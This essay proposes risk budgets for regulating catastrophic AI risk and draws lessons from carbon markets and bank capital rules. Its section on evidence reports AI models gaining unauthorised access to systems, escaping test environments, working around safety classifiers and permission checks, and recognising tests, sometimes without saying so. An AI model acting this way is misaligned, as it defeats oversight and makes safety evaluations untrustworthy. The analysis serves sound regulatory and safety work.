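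The guarantee holds only if the test tasks represent real use or the tester can correct for the difference. It also applies to each run separately. If a developer stopped testing when the limit reached 1 in 10,000, and people then ran the system a million times a day, about 100 runs a day could at first produce a new kind of failure. Most might be harmless, but the developer could not tell how many from the limit.

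Near misses are more common than catastrophes and offer another kind of evidence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because a misconfigured test environment connected them to the internet. Britain's AISI reported another case in August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access. Within Anthropic, monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs.

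Records of near misses are good evidence that something needs fixing, but not of how large the risk is, because nobody knows how many near misses to expect for each catastrophe. If one near miss in a thousand would lead to catastrophe, a developer with ten a year would create a 1% yearly risk, or 10,000 points. If the ratio were one in a million, the same developer would create only 10 points. A developer that monitors its models closely will also find more near misses than one that does not.

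Experts can estimate risks that can't be measured directly. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes a government insurance program that would survey experts, including AI developers, and charge each developer a fee based on the estimated risk. The program would pay respondents more for answers that proved more common than the group had predicted. In theory, each respondent then does best by answering honestly, as long as most others do too. Developers would still have a reason to understate their own risk, so Trout suggests making most respondents independent, and either paying much more for good answers or ignoring a developer's own answer when calculating its fee.

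A regulator could estimate risk intensity the same way and learn what developers would otherwise keep to themselves. But honest experts can share a mistake, and there are no past AI catastrophes to check their estimates against.

A safety case combines these kinds of evidence in one argument, so an outsider can see which assumptions the conclusion depends on. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) made a related argument about the company's models in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They concluded there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and another by METR, an independent evaluator.

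An argument like this depends on the quality of the work behind it. While developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. The company did not think these errors created significant risks at that level of capability, but it said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for much more capable models.

Combining evidence also adds less confidence than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has produced a reliable product in all *n* attempts. Someone with no earlier view should put the chance that the next product is reliable at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes, the chance that the next product falls short is still 1 in 12. A long, failure-free test of the new product would lower that chance, but not to anywhere near one in a million.

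### Whether the tests measure safety

Test results are useful only if the tests measure the right thing. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, including 39 for safety. Benchmarks meant to measure the same kind of safety should rank the models in a similar order, but their rankings often agreed only weakly. The rankings from one widely used test of social bias were closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests.

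*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a cruder fault in R-Judge, a benchmark that tests how well models judge whether an AI agent behaved safely. Answering "unsafe" every time earned a better score than five of the systems tested. Benchmark design is part of the problem. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that only 38% of the safety benchmarks it surveyed base their definitions on an established framework, regulation or social standard, and 68% use single, isolated exchanges with a model. A regulator's choice of benchmark could change how it divides the risk budget.

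Unlike a boiler, an AI model may recognise an inspection and behave differently. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google model families, the newest model did best.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave better when they recognise a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link stated awareness of a test to more refusals and inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study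 by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of an advanced model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. Anthropic withheld full results from some tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 for a similar reason, according to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. Counting such remarks may understate the problem, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always say when it was aware of being tested.

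A regulator should treat a result like this as missing evidence, not a pass. It could rely more on records of real use, or ask researchers to examine the model's internal workings for signs that it recognised the test. Both require access that most outsiders do not have.

### Who can check

Developers still do much of the checking themselves. Anthropic, for example, ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house, although outside testers contributed to its decisions about risk and release.

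The European Commission supervises advanced AI models through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, it has had legal powers to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers, The Next Web reported that month. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission may soon investigate test incidents like the one described above. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In October, The Next Web reported that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission may have little power over a model during the tests that show how dangerous it is.

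Britain and the United States have government institutes with technical staff. Britain's AISI ran the August test of Mythos 5 itself, and two of its researchers helped write *EvalDetectBench*. The US government set up its institute within NIST, the national standards agency. The bills before Congress would add a federal regulator. California requires summaries of internal risks, but these can contain only what the developer has found and chosen to include.

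Independent evaluators can sometimes look more closely. Anthropic agreed to give METR wide-ranging access to investigate its test incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The first agreement lasts eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension. A regulator would need a legal right to similar access for as long as the developer holds an allowance, because a company that expected a bad result could otherwise refuse access.

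The regulator would also need people who could interpret what they found. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, assume that regulators have limited expertise and information. They recommend starting with broad safety principles and close oversight, then writing more specific rules as regulators build capacity. An earned allowance leaves less time to learn, because the regulator has to turn the evidence into a number from the start.

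### Giving credit for weak evidence

One way to handle weak evidence is to base allowances on the upper confidence limit of each developer's risk, the highest level the evidence does not rule out at a chosen degree of confidence. A developer with little evidence would then get a smaller share, even if the central estimate of its risk was low.

Anthropic has applied a similar principle to a verbal risk rating. In August 2026 it raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", according to The Next Web, but raised the rating because recent incidents had made it less certain.

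To illustrate the rule, suppose that two more invented developers, E and F, have the same amount of past activity and share 40 risk points. Testers attack E's safeguards 100 times and get through twice, and attack F's 1,000 times and get through 20 times. Both developers have a measured failure rate of 2%, but the upper bound on the true rate, at 95% confidence, is 6.2% for E and 2.9% for F.

In this simplified example, each percentage point of failure adds one risk point per unit of activity. The regulator divides the 40 points using the performance weight from the previous section, 1 ÷ risk intensity.

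| | E | F |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 2 of 100 | 20 of 1,000 |
| Central estimate (points per unit) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Upper limit (points per unit) | 6.2 | 2.9 |
| Allowance using the central estimate | 20 | 20 |
| Allowance using the upper limit | 12.8 | 27.2 |
| Activity permitted using the upper limit | 2.1 | 9.4 |

Each developer could run 10 units under the central estimates. Under the upper limits, E gets less than half as many points as F, and the regulator counts more points against E for each unit. If the true intensity of both developers is 2.0, together they will create only 23 points of risk. The other 17 points are a safety margin, and E can regain some of its activity by providing more evidence.

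Critics could object that this rule rewards the amount of testing instead of safety. A third developer, G, whose safeguards stopped all 100 attacks would have an upper limit of 2.95%, slightly worse than F's 2.89%, even though attackers got through F's safeguards 20 times. This result fits the evidence, since 100 attacks are too few to show that G is safer than F. But it would be unfair if F had more tests only because it could afford them. The regulator could avoid this by running the same number of tests on every developer. If G's safeguards stopped all of 1,000 attacks, its limit would fall to 0.3%.

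The reply is stronger when the test is flawed. If F faced 100,000 attacks and failed 2% of the time, its upper limit would fall to about 2.1%. But if the testers' methods found only half of the weaknesses that real attackers would exploit, F's true failure rate would be 4%, and the extra tests would only have made the regulator more confident in the wrong answer. The regulator should therefore add a margin for errors that repeating the test does not reduce, such as unrepresentative tasks or models that recognise tests. It should also set the number of tests in advance, or use a limit like that of Li, Hays and colleagues, so that a developer gains nothing by stopping when its results happen to look good.

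The clean records that developers could realistically build up are far too short to bring the upper limit for catastrophe itself down to 1 in 10,000. The regulator would have to take the limit from a range of expert or modelled estimates, which may be very wide. If every developer's upper limit were ten times its central estimate, their shares of the budget would stay the same, but the 100 points would permit only a tenth as much activity.

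The regulator could ease the restriction by accepting a lower confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components. At that level, the 3 in the rule of three falls to about 0.7, and a developer could demonstrate a 1-in-10,000 risk with 7,000 clean system-years instead of 30,000. The systems would be no safer, and the public would bear a greater chance that the regulator had underestimated the danger.

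## Keeping total risk from growing

Suppose developer A proves that it has cut its risk intensity by 30%, from 1.0 to 0.7 points per unit of activity. At 40 units of activity, its risk falls from 40 points to 28. If A then grows by 60%, to 64 units, its risk rises to 44.8 points, so the public faces more risk than it did before the improvement. Economists use the word "rebound" for growth that offsets part or all of such an improvement.

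If a developer cuts its intensity by a fraction *r* and its activity grows by a fraction *g*, its total risk rises when:

(1 + g) × (1 − r) > 1, or g > r ÷ (1 − r)

For A, the break-even growth is 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 43%. A developer that halves its intensity can double its activity before its risk exceeds the old level.

An AI company might grow that fast, though a cement company rarely would. Anthropic spent more on compute in the first half of 2026 than Epoch AI estimates it spent on research and inference in all of 2025, although spending is only a rough guide to activity. If a developer's activity doubles every year, its risk intensity has to halve every year to keep its risk steady.

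### How free allowances subsidise growth

Some of that growth would happen under any rule, but a regulator can add to it by giving more allowances to companies that do more. Take a factory that makes *q* tonnes of a product and sells them at price *p*. Each tonne of product causes *i* tonnes of emissions and earns *b* free allowances, and an allowance costs *t*. Production costs *C(q, i)*, which rises if the factory makes more or makes each tonne more cleanly. Its profit is:

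profit = pq − C(q, i) − t(i − b)q

A competitive factory expands until the price of one more tonne just covers the cost of making it, including the cost of allowances:

p = marginal production cost + t(i − b)

If the government instead gave the factory a fixed number of allowances, the gift would raise its profit but would not depend on output. The condition would then be:

p = marginal production cost + ti

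The difference, *tb*, is a subsidy for every extra tonne of product. The reward for becoming cleaner is the same in both cases, since each tonne of emissions avoided saves *t*.

For AI developers, suppose a risk point costs $100,000 and the regulator gives one free point for each unit of current activity.

| Developer | Risk intensity | Cost of points for one more unit, fixed grant | Cost with a free point per unit |
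|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | $100,000 | $0 |
| A, after improving | 0.7 | $70,000 | −$30,000 |
| D | 4.0 | $400,000 | $300,000 |

Every developer gets a subsidy of $100,000 per unit. Once A reaches 0.7 points of risk per unit, it earns $30,000 from spare points on each new unit, even though that unit adds 0.7 points of risk.

Fischer (2001), in *Rebating Environmental Policy Revenues*, analyzed how such a subsidy affects a whole industry. In the model, competitive firms can reduce pollution by producing more cleanly or by producing less. The best policy uses both methods, with the cost of the pollution's harm included in the price so that customers buy less. Allowances tied to output remove most or all of that cost from the price. As a result, if the regulator fixes emissions per unit at the ideal level, total emissions are too high. If it caps total emissions instead, the cap holds, but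 the allowance price rises and firms must spend more on cleaning up each unit to make room for the extra output.

A related problem arises in a market with only a few companies. Fischer, in *Market Power and Output-Based Refunding of Environmental Policy Revenues*, studied schemes that tax emissions and refund the money by market share. A company with 40% of the market would get back 40 cents of every dollar it paid, so cutting its tax by a dollar would save it only 60 cents. Fischer found that in a market with two firms, refunding by market share leads to higher output and emissions than a fixed refund. A regulator that charged AI developers for risk would have the same reason not to refund the money by market share.

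Governments accepted the subsidy in emissions trading because it limits carbon leakage by keeping production at home. *Assessing Policy Support for Emissions-Intensive and Trade-Exposed Industries* (Dobson and Winter, 2018) cites a review of 25 studies that typically put this leakage at 5% to 25%, with an average of 14%. At that average, a country that cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes causes 14 more tonnes elsewhere. *Updating the Allocation of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Permits* (Fowlie, 2010) shows that an output subsidy can be worth its cost when the rules don't cover some polluters. Under a cap, though, other industries have to offset any extra emissions from the subsidised one.

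The main reason for the subsidy is to prevent leakage, so it would not apply to an international body that covered every AI developer. A national regulator might have a stronger reason to offer the subsidy than any climate ministry does. If A gave up 10 units of activity at 1.0 point each, and an unregulated foreign company as dangerous as D picked up only 2.5 of them at 4.0 points each, the world's total risk would be unchanged.

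### A better average and a larger total

Regulators sometimes limit a company's average emissions per unit of output without limiting its total output. Holland, Hughes and Knittel (2009) studied such a rule in *Greenhouse Gas Reductions under Low Carbon Fuel Standards?*, a limit on the average carbon emissions per unit of energy in the fuels a company sells. In the model, the rule works as a tax on petrol, which is above the limit, and a subsidy for ethanol, which is below it. Ethanol still causes emissions, so total emissions can rise if ethanol sales grow enough to outweigh the fall in petrol.

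An AI developer could face the same choice. Suppose it runs 20 units of a powerful model at 2.0 risk points each and 10 units of a weaker model at 0.5. Its total is 45 points and its average is 1.5. If the regulator demands an average of 1.0, the developer could cut the powerful model to 5 units, which would reduce its total risk to 15 points. It could also keep all 20 units and expand the weaker model to 40. The average would again be 1.0, but the total would rise to 60 points.

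Holland and colleagues simulated a national fuel standard for the United States and found that emissions fell under a broad range of assumptions. In one case, a 10% cut in carbon intensity reduced emissions by 45%. The standard's main fault was its cost, which ranged from $307 to $2,272 per tonne avoided. A standard that compared emissions with past fuel production achieved the same reductions for $60 to $868 per tonne, because companies no longer gained by selling more ethanol.

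These results are less reassuring for AI than they look. In the fuel model, ethanol costs more to produce than petrol, which limits how much companies will add, but an AI developer may find it cheap to add harmless computing that lowers its average. Fischer describes similar dilution when the United States phased lead out of petrol in the 1980s. Refiners that used less lead than the standard allowed could sell credits, and small companies entered the business to dilute leaded petrol with alcohol and earn credits.

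A performance weight adds another incentive, because the subsidy for each unit grows as the company becomes safer. The nearest model is in Böhringer, Fischer and Rivers (2022), in *Intensity-Based Rebating of Emission Pricing Revenues*. Companies pay a carbon price *t* on all their emissions and receive a rebate:

rebate = z × (reference intensity − own intensity) × output

The value of avoiding a tonne of emissions rises from *t* to *t + z*, so companies clean up more. At the same carbon price, they also produce more than they would with a fixed refund, because the rebate grows with output.

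Böhringer and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation of the US economy with a carbon price of $28 per tonne. With fixed refunds, output in energy-intensive, trade-exposed industries fell about 1.75% and their emissions fell about 10%. With the intensity-based rebate, output fell less and emissions per unit fell about 27%. The rebate made avoiding a tonne worth about $160 to these industries. The average cost to the economy rose from about $12 to $15 per tonne avoided, because the rebate favoured cleaner production over cheaper ways to reduce emissions.

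So a reward for lower intensity need not raise the total. Output would have had to grow by 37% to cancel a 27% cut in intensity, and in the simulation output shrank. But the same reward could leave total risk higher in an industry that was already growing quickly. *Rebating revenues from unilateral emissions pricing* found that intensity-based rebates usually do better than output-based ones when governments charge far too little for emissions. This supports giving performance some weight for AI, since developers now pay nothing for each point of catastrophic risk.

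### China's carbon market

China's carbon market, the largest in the world, runs on an intensity rule. It covers 3,680 major emitters in power, steel, cement and aluminium, according to Xinhua's *China's carbon market expands as annual trading volume hits record high* (2026). They emit about 8.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, more than 65% of the national total.

China's latest carbon allocation plan keeps the allowances free and bases them on emissions per unit of product, as the *People's Daily* reported in *全国碳市场配额分配相关方案印发* (2026). Companies with lower emissions per unit have larger surpluses. A power company that generates more electricity also receives more allowances, so the total can grow with demand.

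*China's Unconventional Nationwide CO₂ Emissions Trading System* (Goulder, Long and colleagues, 2020) modelled the power sector before the market opened. It estimated that China's system would cost 47% more than a cap that achieved the same reduction, because the implicit subsidy gives companies less reason to cut generation and leads some to generate more. The estimated environmental benefits were still about three times the costs. *China's Nationwide CO₂ Emissions Trading System* (Goulder and colleagues, 2023) modelled the whole economy and put the climate benefits at five times the costs. It also found that auctioning some allowances could reduce the costs by at least 30%.

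China's national targets leave similar room for growth. CREA, a research group that studies energy and air pollution, reports in *Beyond the headline targets* (2026) that the current five-year plan sets no absolute limit on national emissions. The plan's main binding target is a 17% cut in carbon dioxide per unit of GDP between 2025 and 2030. By the break-even formula, emissions will still rise if the economy grows by more than about 20% over those five years (3.8% a year). The target for power generation is a cut of more than 10% in carbon dioxide per unit of electricity. CREA calculates that power emissions could still rise by roughly 15% if generation grows by 5% a year.

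The carbon market's own target is weaker still. Xinhua's *China's national carbon emissions market sees trading volume top 930 mln tonnes* (2026) reports a target of cutting emissions per unit of product by around 3%. Production growth of a little over 3% would cancel that cut.

China's government plans to move to absolute caps. Guidelines from August 2025 call for these caps from as early as 2027 in industries with relatively stable emissions, and for a cap-and-trade system with some auctioning by 2030. ICAP's *China issues landmark guidelines to transition to absolute cap and expand scope* explains that under a cap, companies that produce more will no longer automatically receive more allowances. In September 2026, CREA said the market was moving in this direction but found that most of China's numerical targets still concerned intensity.

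Starting with stable industries makes the change easier, because a cap near current emissions threatens few expansion plans. An AI regulator that waited for activity to stabilise might not impose a cap until after the years when risk grew fastest.

### Ways to limit the total

A risk regulator could limit growth in total risk through the total, the activity baseline, the benchmark or the size of each developer's allowance. Suppose developer A has improved to 0.7 points per unit and grown to 64 units, while the regulator still credits B, C and D with 30, 20 and 10 units. Before any adjustment, each developer receives an allowance of one point per unit.

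| Rule | A's points | Points for B, C and D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 64 | 60 | 124 |
| Fixed total with a correction factor | 51.6 | 48.4 | 100 |
| Allowances based on past activity | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Benchmark lowered by 10% | 57.6 | 54 | 111.6 |
| Ceiling of 50 points per developer | 50 | 60 | 110 |

The correction factor keeps the total at 100 however fast developers grow. But when A grows, B, C and D lose a combined 11.6 points, though they have become no more dangerous, while A has 6.8 points more than it needs. Each developer therefore has a reason to expand just to protect its share.

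Basing allowances on past activity removes that incentive. A keeps its 40 points, which allow it to run 57 units at its new intensity. To run 64 units, it must buy 4.8 points or lower its intensity further, to 0.625. But a permanent baseline would favour companies that were already large, and updating it regularly would bring back the output subsidy.

A declining benchmark keeps total allowances from growing only if it falls as fast as activity grows. If activity grows by 10% a year and the benchmark falls by 5%, total allowances rise by 4.5% a year and are 55% higher after ten years. A regulator could set the rate of decline in advance, so developers would know what to expect. Dobson and Winter recommend making the rate independent of companies' actual intensity, which would avoid the ratchet effect.

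A ceiling on each developer's allowance limits the risk one company can create but not the number of companies, so total risk can still grow. Ten developers at the ceiling of 50 points would together create 500 points of risk.

The best combination is probably a fixed total, a baseline that the regulator updates rarely, and a ceiling that keeps any one company from taking most of the budget. The correction factor would still be useful when new developers joined or the regulator lowered the budget. A declining benchmark could give companies notice of tighter standards, but the regulator should not rely on it to control the total.

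### Risk that the assessment missed

Even a fixed total limits only the risk that assessors have counted. Suppose every unit of A's activity carries another 0.2 points of risk that no test detects. At an assessed intensity of 1.0, A uses its 40 points to run 40 units, and its real risk is 48 points. When its assessed intensity falls to 0.7, the same 40 points allow 57 units, and its real risk rises to 51.4.

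If *u* is the undetected risk per unit and *i* is the assessed intensity, a developer that uses its whole allowance creates:

real risk = allowance × (1 + u ÷ i)

Undetected risk matters more as *i* falls. At an assessed intensity of 0.1, A could run 400 units and create 120 points of real risk, while the regulator would still record only 40. Genuine safety improvements can therefore increase real risk if they don't reduce the dangers that tests miss.

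The regulator could address this by deducting a minimum number of points for each unit, whatever the test results. With a minimum of 0.5, A could run at most 80 units on 40 points, so its undetected risk could not exceed 16 points. But A would earn no extra activity by improving beyond 0.5. A limit on yearly growth would instead give assessors time to look for new dangers before increased activity multiplied them.

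Changes in measurement can also allow total risk to grow. China reported that its carbon intensity fell by 17.7% between 2020 and 2025, after revising the definition and its earlier figures. Under the old definition, CREA found a fall of only 12.4%. If a regulator credited an AI developer with a 17.7% cut in risk per unit of activity when the real cut was 12.4%, the developer could increase its activity by 21.5% under a fixed allowance, and its real risk would rise by about 6%.

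### The case for letting safe activity grow

Developers can still grow under a fixed total. If all four cut their risk intensity by 30%, they could do 43% more work within the same 100 points. It is harder to decide whether the total should rise when safer developers find more useful things to do.

A rigid cap can fail when demand jumps, which is one argument for flexibility. Holland and colleagues recall that California's electricity crisis nearly destroyed a regional market for air-pollution permits, because critics argued that its fixed limits had contributed to high power prices. Goulder and colleagues see China's system as having an advantage because it adjusts automatically to the business cycle. A risk budget that forced hospitals or power companies to switch off AI systems they depended on would face similar pressure.

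Growth by a safe company can also replace more dangerous work. When A expands from 40 to 64 units at 0.7 points each, it adds 16.8 points. If just 4.2 of the 24 new units replace work that D would have done, the total doesn't rise. A regulator that limited A's growth without considering D could leave the public less safe. But a fixed total with trading already allows for this replacement, because A can buy the points that D no longer needs.

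The argument from the business cycle is weaker for catastrophic risk than for carbon. A country that emits too much in a boom can emit less later, but nobody can make up for a catastrophe by being more careful later. If the benefits of AI justify more danger, a regulator can raise the budget from 100 points to 110 and defend the decision in public. Under an intensity rule, the total could rise by the same amount without anyone deciding that the extra risk was worth taking.

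## Protecting the safety measure from gaming

Every rule described so far lets a developer do more when assessors lower their estimate of its risk. The developer can earn a lower estimate by making its work safer, but it may be easier to lower the estimate without reducing the risk. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, which is often stated as the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Charles Goodhart's original warning, in 1975, was that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a government relies on it for control.

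*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail, each of which could affect a safety score that earns allowances.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest scores also means choosing the luckiest | A developer gets a large allowance because the testers who attacked its model had a bad week |
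| Extremal | A relationship that holds for ordinary scores fails at extreme ones | Models that refuse more dangerous requests are usually safer, but one that refuses nearly everything drives users to a model without safeguards |
| Causal | The score and safety have a common cause, so raising the score does not improve safety | Careful companies tend to employ more safety staff, so a careless company hires some and gives them no say over releases |
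| Adversarial | Companies exploit the measure for their own ends | A developer trains its model on the regulator's test questions |

Adversarial failure happens only when someone wants to beat the test, but a score can mislead in the other three ways even if every developer is honest.

### Luck among the best scores

Suppose half of the variation in developers' scores comes from real differences in safety and half is noise, such as which attacks the testers happened to try. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top 10% of developers average about 1.75 standard deviations better than the mean. The best estimate of their real advantage is:

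real advantage = measured advantage × (real variance ÷ total variance)

That is 1.75 × 0.5, or about 0.88 standard deviations. If the regulator tested the same developers again, their average lead would probably fall by half, because they were selected partly because of good luck on the first test.

The four developers in the running example have an average risk intensity of 2.25 points per unit. If half of the variation between them is noise, the best estimate for A is about 1.6 rather than the measured 1.0, and the best estimate for D is about 3.1 rather than 4.0. Under the ETS-style rule, the regulator would expect to allow 100 points of risk but would actually allow about 129. Under the performance-weighted rule, the actual total would be about 141, because that rule gives more of the activity to A, whose score is probably the most affected by luck.

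Averaging several independent tests would reduce the noise in each developer's safety estimate. With four tests, noise would fall to a fifth of the total variance, so 80% of the measured advantage would be real. The regulator could also move every estimate part of the way towards the average before calculating allowances. That would be unfair to a developer that had earned its excellent score, and with only four developers the average is itself uncertain.

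### Safety work that no test measures

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) explains another problem with rewarding a score. In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, some of which are easier to measure than others. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a stronger reward for the measured ones draws effort away from the rest. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test results may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. When the neglected work is important enough, a fixed salary can be better than any bonus.

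In the earlier case, tests miss 0.2 points of developer A's risk per unit. Suppose A moves ten researchers from studying whether its models might have hidden aims, which no test measures, to blocking the attacks that official testers use. Its assessed intensity falls from 1.0 to 0.9, which the regulator would record as an improvement, but its undetected risk rises from 0.2 to 0.4 points per unit. With 40 points, A can now run 44 units instead of 40, and its real risk rises from 48 points to 58.

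A regulator could weaken the reward for the score, or it could require the unmeasured work directly, for instance by making A keep a certain number of researchers on it. But the regulator can count researchers much more easily than it can judge whether they are making progress.

### Cement plants at the threshold

The EU created a natural experiment in gaming when it tried to stop idle factories from collecting free allowances. From 2013, a plant whose output had fallen below half its historical level lost half its allowances for the following year. Below a quarter, it lost three-quarters, and below a tenth, it lost them all. Output in 2012 determined the first allocation under this rule, and by then cement demand had collapsed in several countries.

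*EU ETS, Free Allocations and Activity Level Thresholds* (Branger, Ponssard and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the temptation with a plant that historically produced one million tonnes of clinker but now has demand for only 400,000. By making another 100,000 tonnes, the plant could reach the 50% threshold and keep allowances worth €2.9 million, while the extra emissions would cost it €0.64 million. It would therefore gain overall unless it lost more than about €23 on each extra tonne.

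The researchers studied 246 plants. Output figures were not public, so they inferred production from emissions, which rise and fall almost in step with it. They then estimated how much each plant would have made without the thresholds, based on national cement consumption, GDP and features such as the plant's size and whether it was on the coast.

In the countries with the weakest demand, 50 plants should have lost allowances, but only 20 did. Across the EU, companies made an estimated 6.4 million tonnes of unnecessary clinker, about 5% of total output, and emitted an extra 5.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. In Spain, output was 28% higher than it would otherwise have been, and in Greece it was 56% higher. Companies exported some of the surplus, moved production between their own plants and put more clinker in their cement than they needed to.

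| Allocation rule | Free allowances for 2013 (millions) |
|---|---|
| No thresholds | 144.5 |
| Thresholds, if no plant had gamed them | 123.2 |
| Thresholds, as plants responded | 138.1 |
| Allowances proportional to output | 98.2 |

Gaming therefore cancelled about 70% of the reduction that the thresholds should have achieved. These figures depend on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and the 95% interval for the extra clinker is 2.3 to 10.2 million tonnes. But plants in the weak-demand countries clustered just above the 25% and 50% marks, which is hard to explain without gaming, and company executives had confirmed the practice in interviews for an earlier study.

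An AI regulator that sorted developers into grades would create the same temptation. In the earlier example of grades, developer B lost 14 points after a tiny rise in its measured intensity, so it would have good reason to spend heavily on whatever brought that measure back down. A sliding scale removes the sudden drop, but allowances proportional to output subsidise growth.

A smooth rule can also fail if it covers only part of the process. *Solving the clinker dilemma with hybrid output-based allocation* (Branger and Sato, 2015) shows that if allowances depend on clinker output, a company loses its incentive to use less clinker in its cement. If they depend on cement output, the company can import clinker and sell the allowances it saves, and the emissions move abroad. The paper proposes two benchmarks, one for the carbon intensity of clinker and one for the share of clinker in cement.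 An AI developer could similarly pay a contractor to run its most dangerous experiments, unless the regulator counted them against the developer's allowance.

### Banks that assessed their own risk

Banking offers a closer parallel to an earned risk allowance. Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors do. Under the international Basel II rules, which took effect in Germany in 2007, a bank could use its own risk models to calculate how much capital it needed. The lower the risk it calculated, the more it could lend with the same capital.

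*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used German central bank records of large business loans from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 applied to use their own models to set capital requirements, and these banks made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so during the transition a bank's own estimates of borrower risk affected the capital requirement for some of its loans but not for others.

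| Loans from the 45 banks | Own estimate set the capital requirement | Standard rule set it |
|---|---|---|
| Average reported chance of default within a year | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual yearly default rate | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The loans that looked safer on paper defaulted more often. The banks also charged more interest on them, which suggests they knew about the risk.

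Different kinds of borrower could explain those averages, so the study's main test compares estimates for the same company in the same year. Many companies borrowed from two of these banks, one whose estimate affected its capital requirement and one whose estimate did not. Both banks were predicting the same event, but the reported chance of default was 22% to 29% lower where it affected the capital requirement. For a typical borrower, that reduced the requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. If regulators had used actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates, required capital for loans under the banks' own models would have been €34.7 billion (76%) higher.

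The underestimation was greatest where banks had the most to gain, such as at banks with little spare capital. It was also worse under the version of the rules that gave banks more discretion. Large banks benefited most because few others could afford the models. Banks that adopted the models increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others.

Behn and colleagues found the extra optimism in loans made after the reform. When an existing loan moved to the new rules, its reported risk did not change significantly. The researchers do not accuse the banks of fraud. One possible reason, which fits Holmström and Milgrom's theory, is that a loan officer's private doubts about a company are hard for a supervisor to verify, and recording them would now require the bank to hold more capital.

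Supervisors had also examined every model before approving it, and banks had to show they had already used it for at least three years. The approved models were better than the others at telling which borrowers would default, but they underestimated the overall level of risk. An AI regulator that checked only whether a developer's assessments ranked its models correctly by risk would miss the same error.

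The study does not weigh the extra risk against the benefits of more lending, and it allows for other interpretations of the results. But the comparison within the same company makes it hard to blame the gap on bad luck or a difference in borrowers.

### A floor under the models

Bank regulators responded by limiting how much a bank can gain from its own models. They calculate capital requirements from risk-weighted assets, which count a risky loan more heavily than a safe one. Under the output floor agreed in 2017, a bank must use the higher of two figures:

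risk-weighted assets = the higher of (own models' figure) and (72.5% × standard figure)

*Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose own models produce a figure of 76, while the standard method produces 140. The floor is 72.5% of 140, or 101.5. With a capital requirement of 8%, the floor raises the capital the bank needs from 6.08 to 8.12. This is still less than the 11.2 required under the standard method, so good models keep some of their value.

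Governments are at different stages of adopting the floor. The EU is phasing it in, from 50% in 2025 to 72.5% in 2030. At the 2026 level of 55%, the floor for the bank in the example would be 77, barely above the bank's own figure. Britain will start applying its final rules in January 2027, according to the European financial think tank Eurofi (2026). The accounting firm KPMG gives January 2030 as the end of the phase-in.

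In March 2026, the United States instead proposed to stop the largest banks from using their own models for most kinds of risk, which would leave little need for a general floor. Gayed (2026) reports in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* that the Federal Reserve's board will vote on final rules on 10 December.

European banks want a weaker output floor. The French supervisor wants permanent changes too, but Finnish and Dutch supervisors are resisting (Wilkes, *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor*, 2026). The EU plans banking reforms by early 2027 (Euronews, *EU plans banking reform by early 2027 to unlock billions in investment*, 2026). Arnal and Lannoo, who defend the floor, warn that a series of exceptions could slowly erode it, even if each looked reasonable on its own.

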